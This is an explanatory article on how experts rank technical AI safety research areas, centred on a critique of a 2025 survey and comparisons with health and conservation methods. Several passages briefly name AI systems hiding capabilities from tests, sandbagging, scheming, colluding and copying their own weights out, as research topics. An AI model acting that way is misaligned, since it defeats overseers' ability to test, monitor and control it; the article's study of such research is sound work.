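# Expert elicitation of priorities for technical AI safety research

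## What it means to ask experts which AI safety research matters most

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work that aims to make AI systems more trustworthy rather than more powerful. It includes experiments on AI models, software for supervising them and hardware for guarding them. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international statement of research priorities, excludes research on AI policy, but some later exercises cover both technical and policy research. Money and trained researchers are scarce in the field, so funders, governments and research groups ask specialists which parts of it deserve more. This is called expert elicitation when the organisers follow a set procedure that lets them compare and combine the specialists' judgements.

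### Four research areas

Organisers start from a list, and each item on the list is a research area. Four examples give an idea of the range.

Testing for dangerous capabilities means finding out, ideally before release, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. Testers may set the model hacking exercises or run an "uplift study", which measures how much more a would-be attacker can do with the model than without it. Testing has become harder because some models can now recognise a test and may hide what they can do. The priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include tests that still work on such models.

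Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They hope to use the answer to predict or change the model's behaviour. A "probe", for instance, is a simple detector that reads the internal numbers and signals when the model seems to be doing something harmful. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that real-world applications had been limited and that interpretability had seldom beaten methods that don't look inside the model.

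Research on overseeing agents deals with AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These systems may write files, use websites or hand work to other agents. Researchers look for ways to monitor such a system while it runs and to stop it when it goes wrong. The monitor is often a second AI model, so someone also has to establish that the monitor is trustworthy.

The fourth example is protecting model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences: confidential computing, which keeps the weights inside a sealed part of the hardware even while the model runs, and purpose-built modules that resist tampering.

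Specialists often call this last kind of work AI security, which protects the system itself, and use "AI safety" only for the study of how systems behave. The distinction matters mainly when comparing lists, because some cover both and some only one. A more practical problem is that the four areas need different experts. Someone who designs secure chips may have no informed opinion on whether probes work, and a good virologist may have no informed opinion on chips or probes.

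### The choice a funder faces

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and named 21 research areas it hoped to support. A few months later, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reported ratings of 105 research areas by 53 specialists. It treated $10 million over two years as a practical amount of extra investment in any one area, so Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have paid for four areas at that level.

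Safety funders mostly cannot judge research by how much harm past projects prevented. The worst harms that this research aims to prevent, such as an AI-assisted epidemic, have not happened, and nobody can count the epidemics that a project averted. Researchers can measure more immediate results, such as whether a monitor catches more simulated sabotage than its predecessor or a model refuses more harmful requests, but how far these results carry over outside the laboratory is an open research question. The 2026 Singapore document describes persistent gaps between what tests suggest about AI agents and how reliably those agents perform real tasks. It also reports that developers regularly game new benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) or exhaust their usefulness.

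Experienced specialists can therefore disagree about whether the same work was worth doing. For example, a commenter writing as Buck argued under Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, that mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's inner workings) had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. Open Philanthropy, however, had devoted seven of its 21 research areas to making models more transparent. No dataset settles the disagreement, because it depends on what those people would have achieved if they had worked on something else.

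Funders have to rely on judgement here in place of data, and those who don't collect judgements systematically will still be relying on someone's. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without guidance, funding tends to go to the most visible laboratories and fashionable research, at the expense of less-publicised work that might achieve more.

Mistakes are also hard to correct, because the field depends on few donors. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) puts philanthropic spending on AI safety and security research at roughly $1 for every $400 spent on making AI more capable. Most of the funders are in the United States and Britain, and when one withdraws, no other is ready to fund its grantees. This happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine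 months.

Much more funding may become available. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that in September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. One per cent of that would be ten times Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in November that Anthropic had since listed, and asked how exposed safety funders are to a crash in AI valuations. Whether or not the full amount arrives, a method for choosing among research areas is worth more when there is more money to allocate.

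### Three criteria and a scale

"Which research matters most?" bundles several questions together, and a specialist who answers it in one go leaves everyone guessing which of them came first in their mind. Designers of priority-setting exercises commonly separate three criteria:

- *Importance* is how much solving an area's problems would reduce harm.
- *Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of extra money or effort would bring.
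- *Neglectedness* is how little money or effort an area receives now, compared with what it could use.

An area can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service might prevent enormous harm, but $10 million might barely get the hardware work started. Interpretability could be important and tractable but still a poor choice for the next grant if large companies already fund most of the good ideas. O'Brien and colleagues asked their specialists only about importance and tractability. Neglectedness can in principle be measured by counting grants and papers, but the records are incomplete. According to the Paris Peace Forum, there is no shared map of which work at the intersection of AI and cybersecurity has funding.

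Organisers often turn these judgements into numbers with a five-point agreement scale. Each expert reads a statement, for example that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant and measurable progress in cyber evaluations, and answers strongly disagree, disagree, neutral, agree or strongly agree. The organisers code the answers from 1 to 5 and take the average. Three experts who answer 5, 4 and 3 produce a mean of 4, and so do three who answer 5, 5 and 2, even though one of them disagrees with the statement. Careful organisers therefore report the spread of the answers along with the mean.

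Many questionnaires also offer "I don't know", which is easy to confuse with "neutral". A neutral answer counts as a 3 and pulls the average towards the middle, while "I don't know" is left out of the average. If specialists who know nothing about an area choose "neutral", their answers make it look like a middling priority.

Even with careful averaging, the scale is also limited because it measures how firmly people agree with a statement, which is only loosely related to the size of the effect. A specialist who is certain that an area would bring "significant" progress gives it a 5, whether they expect a modest step or a transformation of the field.

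### Agendas, consensus documents, surveys and workshops

Funders looking for expert advice on research priorities will find four kinds of publication, which are hard to tell apart by title. Nearly all the titles contain "priority" or "priorities", and Gekker and colleagues subtitled their paper "A Field-Wide Agenda" although it is a workshop ranking.

A research agenda is one group's list of the work it wants to see. Some agendas are broad. *Our priority research areas*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts from two challenges, how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Open Philanthropy's agenda divided the work into much narrower areas and gave a rough order of preference, with a star on its staff's eight favourites and a dagger on three for which they would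 set a high bar. An agenda usually comes with reasons and often with project ideas, so a funder who shares the group's view of the danger can act on it at once. But a list reflects who wrote it. Open Philanthropy said its areas leaned towards those its grant evaluators already knew, and it did not present them as the most important in any objective sense. When a research area is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the group thought little of it or had nobody on staff who understood it.

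The two Singapore texts are consensus documents. Organisers circulate a draft and revise it until the contributors broadly accept it, usually without scores or ranks. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the 2026 meeting, including employees of rival companies and government institutes. When such a mixed group accepts a research area as worthwhile, a funder can be fairly sure that support for it extends beyond one school of thought. But a contributor who considers an area harmless but minor has no reason to press for its removal, so readers can't tell from the finished text whether ten contributors or ninety would have put it near the top. If the text endorses dozens of areas and a funder can afford only four, it gives the funder little help in choosing among them.

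In a survey ranking, specialists rate the research areas separately, and the organisers combine the ratings into a ranked list. O'Brien and colleagues' survey is the main example in AI safety. The funder gets an order and some idea of how much the specialists disagreed. Because nobody hears anyone else's answer, a famous specialist has no more influence than an obscure one. But the order depends heavily on who replies, and it can look more exact than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' survey had 53 people spread over 105 areas, and some areas received only three ratings.

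Gekker and colleagues instead interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in an expert workshop. More than 20 people contributed in all, producing two top-ten lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness. Participants in a workshop ranking can ask what an item means before they score it, and they may change their minds because they heard a good argument or because a senior colleague spoke first. The group is small and the organisers choose it, so their own position matters more than in a large survey. Three of the authors disclosed that they work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers.

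Another type of exercise looks similar but asks experts to rate risks rather than research. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 specialists on average gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued, according to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post on the results. One of the risks they judged most severe was competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and countries to get ahead of each other. A funder could agree and still find little for a technical researcher to do about it. Ranking research also requires judging what research can change, which the risk ratings do not cover.

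### What experts were asked before 2025

Agendas and overviews came first. In 2024, Usman Anwar and colleagues published a structured account of the open technical problems in making large language models safe, and Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues published another overview. O'Brien and colleagues, who built much of their list from Anwar's, observed that neither had tried to rank research directions. That was reasonable for authors who wanted to draw researchers into a new field, since newcomers need to know what the problems are before considering which matter most.

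There were also surveys of experts, but they asked different questions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning researchers whether AI safety should have more or less priority than it had, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". Support had grown a good deal since a similar survey in 2016, when 47 per cent wanted it to have more priority, although the paper cautioned that different definitions of "AI safety" might account for some of the change. Such answers are useful for tracking opinion, but they don't help somebody choose between interpretability and cyber evaluations. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues did ask experts about specific measures, but these were governance practices. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, the consultancy AE Studio asked alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals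 their developers intend) about their backgrounds, personalities and views on topics in the field.

Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked specialists which research direction or other activity would do most to reduce existential risk, how it would work, and whether it could backfire. Open interviews bring out reasoning that a five-point scale cannot capture. But the questions changed gradually, the wording varied, and each person named a favourite without having to judge everyone else's, so one cannot average the answers or compare the runners-up. O'Brien and colleagues describe their survey as the first to quantify expert judgement across a comprehensive set of technical research areas. Its common list and common scale were new, though specialists had been giving their opinions on the question for years.

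## How the 2025 survey of 53 specialists was run and what it found

O'Brien and colleagues published their survey in May 2025 for funders, from philanthropic foundations to government agencies. Three of the eight authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*, which comments on the American government's 2025 plan for AI research, cites the survey as one reason to listen to the institute's advice. The survey also appears in the 2025 programme of ICML, a machine learning conference, with "safety" replacing "reliability" in the title, so anyone collecting evidence on research priorities could count it twice by mistake.

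### The list and the questions

Much of the survey's list of research areas came from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, in which Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) described 18 unsolved problems with large language models (LLMs) and more than 200 research questions. Some of its headings became research areas almost word for word, including "Managing Conflicts between Different Values", which ranked tenth.

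O'Brien and colleagues limited their list of research areas to technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, including the chips and data centres it runs on, and left out policy and governance. Over about three weeks in October and November 2024, they reviewed a draft one-to-one with about 15 specialists, who proposed additions, deletions and new wording. The authors decided which proposals to accept and acknowledge that their choices may have biased the list. After a small pilot in December, they reworded the rating scales and some of the descriptions. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories, each with three to seven areas.

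Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and saw only the areas in those categories, so nobody had to rate all 105. Each category took roughly ten minutes. For each area, respondents read a short description and rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. They could also answer "Don't know" or skip the area.

The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into use "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Respondents could also comment on how to measure progress in an area, what obstacles it faced and which areas were missing from the list.

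The authors ranked the areas by a promise score, which is an area's mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, up to a maximum of 25. They multiplied the two because they thought an area had to do well on both to deserve priority. An area with a 5 for importance and a 1 for tractability scores only 5, while one with a 3 for each scores 9.

### Who replied

Most of the people the authors invited had written papers used in the survey as examples of work in each area. The authors found the others through further reading or specialists' recommendations. They sent the first 470 invitations on 21 December 2024, followed by three reminders in January. Some categories still had few responses, so on 22 February they invited another 45 people. By 4 March 2025 they had sent 515 invitations and received ratings from 53 respondents.

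This response rate, about one in ten, is low for 515 hand-picked specialists, and nobody knows how the rest would have rated the areas. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as roughly comparable to the 15 per cent in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), but that survey went to more than 20,000 people, and response rates tend to fall as invitation lists grow. That paper cites an analysis that puts the expected rate for a list of that size at about 10 per cent, compared with a median of 26 per cent across 199 surveys. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) heard from 51 of 92 experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a model for their method.

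Forty-three of the 53 specialists answered questions about themselves. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profit organisations. Only one worked mainly for a government. The main field was machine learning or computer science for 84 per cent and public policy for 7 per cent. The most common length of experience was five to ten years. The authors publish no breakdown by research area, so readers can't tell whether any of the three people who rated tests for biological and chemical weapons risks had a background in biology or chemistry.

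The respondents made 546 assessments, each giving one person's view of one area. That averages about ten areas per person and five people per area, but some areas drew far more people than others. Sixteen people rated the most popular area. The authors dropped the 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either scale, which left 76 to rank. More than a third of these had only three or four ratings for importance.

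### The highest-ranked areas

The table lists the first 19 places, with the number of raters in brackets. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that an area needed a mean of at least 4 ("agree") on both scales to count among the "most promising". The last column shows which areas met that threshold.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score | At least 4 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
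| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | Yes |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | Yes |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | Yes |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | Yes |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | Yes |
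| 6 | Finding and dealing with latent or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | Yes |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 | Yes |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 | Yes |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 | Yes |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 | Yes |
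| 11 | Safety and emergent abilities when AI agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 | No |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | No |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | Yes |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 | Yes |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | Yes |
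| 16 | Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | Yes |
| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 | No |
| 18 | Network effects and destabilising dynamics in agent ecosystems | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 | No |
| 19 | Pluralistic value alignment | 4.00 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 16.00 | Yes |

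The published shortlist consists of the first 15 rows of the full results, apparently without the survey's own test applied. The areas ranked 11 and 12 fail that test on tractability. Those ranked 16 and 19 pass but are missing, although rank 16 has the same score as rank 15. The mistake is easy to overlook because exactly 15 areas in the full results pass, so the list has the right length. A funder choosing from the shortlist would see two areas that failed the test and miss two that passed: how AI agents share information with each other, and how a model can accommodate several value systems at once.

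The top-ranked area is predicting which new abilities will appear as developers make models larger. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. The survey's rules would have excluded it from the ranking if it had received one fewer rating.

The sixth-ranked area has much better support. It covers abilities that standard tests miss, including those hidden by "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sixteen people rated it. The published mean and variance for tractability fit only one set of answers, twelve 4s and four 5s, so every rater agreed that $10 million would bring real progress. Fifteen of the 16 also agreed that the area is important, and one was neutral. No other result in the survey had both this many raters and this little disagreement.

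O'Brien and colleagues conclude that specialists want to avoid being caught unprepared by dangerous capabilities. They group eight of the top ten areas under this aim: six kinds of evaluation, the forecasting of new abilities, and the monitoring of agents. They say the result corroborates the survey by Schuett and colleagues, but Schuett and colleagues asked a different question. In their survey, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities. A respondent could agree with that without believing that more research money would improve the tests.

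The category "improving the science of AI evaluation" provides stronger support for evaluation research. Its five areas each had 14 to 16 raters, and all five ranked in the top 25. The case for evaluation research therefore doesn't depend on the few people who rated tests for weapons or hacking.

Research on groups of interacting AI agents also ranked highly, with all six areas in the top 18. The authors interpret this as a sign of growing concern about such systems. That may well be true, but a single survey can't establish it without an earlier figure for comparison.

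The written comments add some warnings that the scores leave out. One respondent feared that research on predicting new abilities would help developers make models more capable, which could cancel out the safety benefit, and wanted the money to go to independent researchers and academic laboratories that need access to the newest models. Comments on monitoring agents pointed to an overlap with surveillance and favoured systems outside direct government control. Respondents also recommended that designers of AI evaluations borrow from experimental psychology, for instance in checking that a test measures what it is supposed to.

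### Important areas that $10 million might not advance

The paper's second list, for funders with more money or patience, contains the nine areas with a mean importance of at least 4 and the largest gaps between importance and tractability.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 41 |
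| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 12 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 31 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 |
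| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 47 |

Six of the nine are security work. Access control means restricting and checking every route to a model's weights. Supply chain integrity means ensuring that nobody has tampered with the underlying hardware or software. Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights to an outside machine. The last two rows come from alignment research. Eliciting latent knowledge aims to find out what a model knows but does not report. Iterated distillation and amplification uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones by splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check.

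Of these nine areas, only access control and self-exfiltration had a mean tractability below 3, the neutral point. O'Brien and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when their summary describes the areas as important but "not tractable" with $10 million over two years. For five of the nine, raters leaned towards agreeing that $10 million would bring significant progress, though less firmly than for the top areas. Confidential computing even finished 23rd overall, ahead of two-thirds of the ranked areas.

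Research on how language models reason appears on both the list of good uses for a modest grant and the list of long-term projects for a large budget. Its scores (5 for importance, 3.5 for tractability) fit the second list better.

The authors advise governments and other large funders to start bigger security programmes lasting two to five years. This may be good advice, but the ratings can't confirm it, because nobody asked the respondents what $100 million would achieve. A low tractability score can mean that the sum is too small, or that money can't remove the obstacle, such as a shortage of people or a company's refusal to give outsiders access to its systems.

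### The bottom of the table

A specialist who answers "neutral" to both statements gives an area a score of 9, and only nine of the 76 areas scored lower. Most specialists were at least mildly in favour of most areas they rated, which is unsurprising because they had chosen the categories themselves. For the same reason, it means little that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, a result the authors emphasise.

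The three lowest scores went to optimisation and loss landscape analysis (4.67), the implicit bias of optimisation algorithms (6.22) and double descent (6.67), all mathematical research into why neural network training works as well as it does. Each had three raters, as did theoretical foundations of deep learning, which ranked 68th. These four areas make up one category, so the same three people probably rated them all. They had picked the category as one they knew, which makes their low ratings harder to attribute to ignorance, but three people is a small sample.

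Among areas with at least ten raters, some of the lowest-ranked were control theory applied to AI safety (rank 72), causal incentives (rank 71) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (rank 69), which uses one model's judgements to train another.

O'Brien and colleagues see a clear preference among specialists for practical evaluation over theory. The best evidence is the low ranking of theoretical foundations and provable safety, a category that includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave safely. None of its six areas, each rated by 10 to 12 specialists, ranked higher than 45th.

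The divide is less clear once the sorting of the areas is taken into account. The survey paper classifies the top-ranked area as practical evaluation, although the area's description begins with "formalizing and forecasting" new abilities and also includes the search for scaling laws, the mathematical relationships between a model's size and its performance. Theoretical foundations for evaluation ranked 24th, with about 15 raters, well above most of the practical security work. The specialists may therefore have been less opposed to theory in general than to theory with no obvious use in the next two years. Because people rated only the categories they had chosen, the comparison is largely between evaluation researchers' views of evaluation and theorists' views of theory.

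### Where specialists agreed and where they split

The authors measured disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and averaged the figures for importance and tractability. The five areas with the most agreement were these:

- detecting latent capabilities (0.29)
- multi-agent security (0.34)
- validating and applying interpretability methods (0.44)
- evaluation methodology and metrics (0.45)
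- monitoring LLM agents (0.47)

All five are in the top 15, partly because ratings can't vary much when their average is close to 5.

The most divisive area, with a variance of 2.80, was building verifiable and robust AI architectures, meaning AI systems designed so that people can prove them safe. The published figures show that its mean importance of 3.92 came from split opinion. At least seven of the 12 raters must have given it a 5, three or four must have disagreed that it was important, and none can have been neutral. On tractability, five people gave it a 5 and three gave it a 1. The area ranked only 45th, even though most of the specialists who know this work think it very important.

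Four of the ten most divisive areas concern the security of hardware and data centres: data centre security, tamper-proofing, monitoring built into hardware, and chips that compute on encrypted data. About seven people rated each area. The authors suggest that specialists disagree fundamentally about how to proceed. If so, a funder would have reason to hear the arguments before starting a large programme in this field.

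The specialists agreed that someone should find out whether interpretability methods work, but disagreed on whether to put more money into the field's central research programme. Validating and applying interpretability methods, which includes checking whether they can be trusted, came 13th with little disagreement. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a model that represent particular ideas or carry out particular steps, came 60th and was the second most divisive area of all. Interpretability foundations came 55th and was also among the ten most divisive. Because all three areas belong to one category, largely the same seven or eight people rated them. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from one panel being more generous than another, which makes this comparison more informative than most in the table.

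### The 29 areas without a rank

Five whole categories are missing from the ranking because too few people chose them: fairness (six areas), ethics (five), privacy (five), accountability (four) and safety in systems other than language models (four). They include research on auditing AI systems, marking text as written by a model, and robots. Four of the seven areas in the category on how language models learn, reason and scale are also missing, although that category contains the top-ranked area.

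The last missing area is evaluations of automated AI research and development, which test how much of AI researchers' work a model can do. The other three areas in its category finished second, third and fifth. This one might have ranked as high, but the survey provides no evidence either way.

Privacy research has no rank, but nobody judged it to be unimportant. Readers could easily mistake a missing rank for a low one, particularly as the authors refer to a ranking of 105 areas. O'Brien and colleagues say they spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories but received uneven replies. They suspect that the many machine learning academics among the respondents favoured topics popular in their own field over privacy and fairness. A funder interested in those two subjects needs another source.

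### The authors' own caveats

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of the survey's weaknesses. They had hoped for more than 53 respondents, and they ask readers to treat the ranking as one piece of evidence among many and its results as "directional". They are considering paying participants in a future round to attract more people. They also say that the two-year horizon and $10 million budget put slower or more expensive research at a disadvantage, which they accepted so that funders could use the results immediately.

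Respondents were also anonymous, so the authors can't check whether people favoured their own research. The authors propose asking about this next time. Some recipients may have forwarded the questionnaire, so the 53 may include people the authors never invited.

The list was incomplete, as respondents named 16 research directions that it lacked, and it was already becoming outdated when the survey was published. The researchers who ran the survey mention the problems raised by reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which work through a question at length before answering. They would like to update the survey continuously.

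They are less careful when they call dangerous-capability evaluations "undercapitalized", since the questionnaire did not cover neglectedness. Part of their evidence is that five of the 31 people who favoured this kind of work wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

### Errors in the report

Apart from the misapplied test for the shortlist, the most consequential error is in the advice to funders. For grants of under $10 million over the next two years, O'Brien and colleagues recommend independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, "scalable oversight tools" and test environments for multi-agent systems, citing high promise and strong consensus. In the survey, scalable oversight is a category covering ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. None of its five areas reached the top 30. The highest-ranked, debate, in which AI models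 argue before a human judge, came 32nd. O'Brien and colleagues may have meant the monitoring of agents, which came fourth but belongs to a different category. A funder who took the phrase literally would pay for research that the specialists ranked in the middle or near the bottom.

The paper also gives 5.2 as the average number of areas each respondent assessed, but that is the average number of assessments per area (546 divided by 105). Respondents assessed an average of 10.3 areas each. The error understates each respondent's influence. A typical respondent affected the scores of about ten areas, so one more or one fewer respondent could have shifted a whole group of scores in the table.

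A third claim needs correcting. The paper states that all the multi-agent areas scored in the top 30 out of 105, and that domain-specific evaluations, which cover weapons, hacking and deception, were the only other category to do so. But the ranking has 76 places, not 105. One of the four domain-specific areas has no rank, and all five areas in the science of evaluation also made the top 30.

The remaining slips are harmless:

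- The authors report a response rate of 10.6 per cent, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3 per cent. If people forwarded the questionnaire, neither figure is exact.
- In the text, the detection of latent capabilities ranks seventh and evaluation methodology 12th. In the table they are sixth and 14th.
- The text gives multi-agent security a tractability of 4.14, and the table gives it 4.00.
- The summary counts eight important but difficult areas, and the table lists nine.
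- The authors place four of the five areas with the most agreement in the top 15, when all five are there. They also count three hardware topics among the ten most divisive areas, when there are four.

O'Brien and colleagues posted the report on 27 May 2025, and its online record lists no corrected version. The full table in the appendix, which includes the number of raters for every score, is a better source for the results than the summary.

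## How health and conservation researchers set priorities

Health and conservation researchers have been ranking research questions for much longer than AI safety specialists, and they have checked what became of some of their old lists. AI safety researchers can learn from three of their procedures: the CHNRI method from global health, the James Lind Alliance's partnerships between patients and clinicians, and the exercises that William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge leads in conservation.

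### The Delphi method

All three draw on the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. An organiser sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then shows the panel a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and the experts answer again. The exercise ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing.

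Anonymity limits the influence of famous panellists, and the feedback lets people correct their oversights. But some people move towards the average simply because it is the average, so the agreement in the last round may be partly conformity.

The later procedures kept different parts of Delphi. Sutherland's scans are the closest, with participants scoring before and after a discussion. The James Lind Alliance also uses more than one round, but holds the last face to face. In CHNRI, people score separately and never see each other's answers. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method: IV. Key conceptual advances* explains that a crowd's combined opinion is useful only if its members don't influence one another.

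### Scoring against fixed criteria: the CHNRI method

The epidemiologist Igor Rudan led the development of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method in 2005 and 2006. Within ten years, it became the most widely used way of setting health research priorities, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025).

Organisers first define the context, including the population, the region and the period in which they hope to see results. They invite experts to propose research questions, then merge duplicates. The experts judge each question against the same criteria, usually five: whether researchers could answer it ethically, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reach the most vulnerable people. A yes counts as 1, a no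 as 0 and an informed "undecided" as 0.5, and scorers leave a blank where they don't know enough. The average for each criterion, as a percentage, shows how optimistic the group is. The overall score is the average of the five percentages, and funders or members of the public can give some criteria more weight.

*Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths* (Yoshida, Martines and colleagues, 2016) describes an exercise run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the charity Save the Children. The organisers invited 200 of the most productive researchers in the field and 400 experts from health programmes, mostly in poorer countries. Of these 600 people, 132 proposed 396 questions, which the organisers reduced to 205 with the help of a two-day workshop. All 600 then received the list, and 91 scored it over eight weeks.

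The highest-ranked question was whether trained health workers could prevent newborn deaths with a simplified resuscitation programme. It scored 96 for answerability, 91 for effectiveness, 94 for deliverability, 77 for impact and 92 for equity, an average of 90. The lowest-ranked question scored 47.

Nine of the top ten questions were about getting existing treatments to more people. The highest-ranked question on preventing premature birth was 129th, although Yoshida, Martines and colleagues think such research might have the largest impact. Scorers doubted that researchers could answer that question, and with the criteria weighted equally, the size of the benefit makes up only a fifth of the score.

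The choice of weights can change the ranking even near the top. The paper gives the scores on every criterion for 11 questions. If impact counted double, the question about better care during labour and birth would rise from tenth to seventh among these 11, and the one about antiseptic treatment of the umbilical cord would drop from ninth to last.

Yoshida, Martines and colleagues write that they divided each question's total score by the number of scorers. Taken literally, this would count every blank answer as a no and penalise questions that few people understand. Anyone copying the method can avoid this by dividing by the number of people who answered that question.

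### Patients and clinicians: the James Lind Alliance

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, began in the early 2000s to give patients, carers and clinicians a say in what researchers study, because their interests can differ widely from researchers' own. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* (Tong, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 14 partnerships in which drug treatments made up 18 per cent of the priorities, while 58 per cent of clinical trials in the same fields tested drugs.

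Each partnership covers one condition or type of care. A recent one updated Britain's priorities for stillbirth research, which an earlier partnership had published in 2015. Heazell, Sobolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Updating unanswered questions for stillbirth research*, give the numbers for every step:

1. In an open survey, 525 people submitted 1,261 questions. Four in five of them were parents or other relatives. The organisers added 24 questions from clinical guidelines.
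2. The organisers removed questions outside the scope, along with spam from bots, and merged the rest into 89.
3. Librarians searched the medical literature and found that ten of the 89 already had good answers, for instance in a systematic review.
4. In a second survey, 441 people each chose up to ten of the remaining 79 questions. A question went forward only if at least a fifth of each group of respondents had chosen it, so the parents could not simply outvote the professionals.
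5. Fifteen people with personal experience of stillbirth and 15 professionals discussed the surviving 26 questions at a workshop and ranked them over three rounds. They had planned a top ten, but three questions tied for tenth place, so the final list has 12.

The top question was how to detect, prevent and treat problems with the placenta.

An open survey may not reach the people most affected. Only 3 per cent of respondents to the first survey were Asian and 4 per cent Black, although these groups account for 19 and 11 per cent of British stillbirths. Heazell and colleagues also point out that asking respondents to choose their favourite questions disadvantages those about rare situations, however much they matter to the few people concerned. Specialised work on secure chips could suffer in the same way if AI researchers voted for their ten favourite areas.

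### Question lists and horizon scans in conservation

Sutherland's best-known list contains 100 questions whose answers would do most to conserve the world's biodiversity. According to *100 Questions to Conserve Global Biodiversity*, 761 conservationists and 12 academics produced 2,291 questions. Scientists and practitioners met in 2008 and cut them to 100 by alternating discussion with voting.

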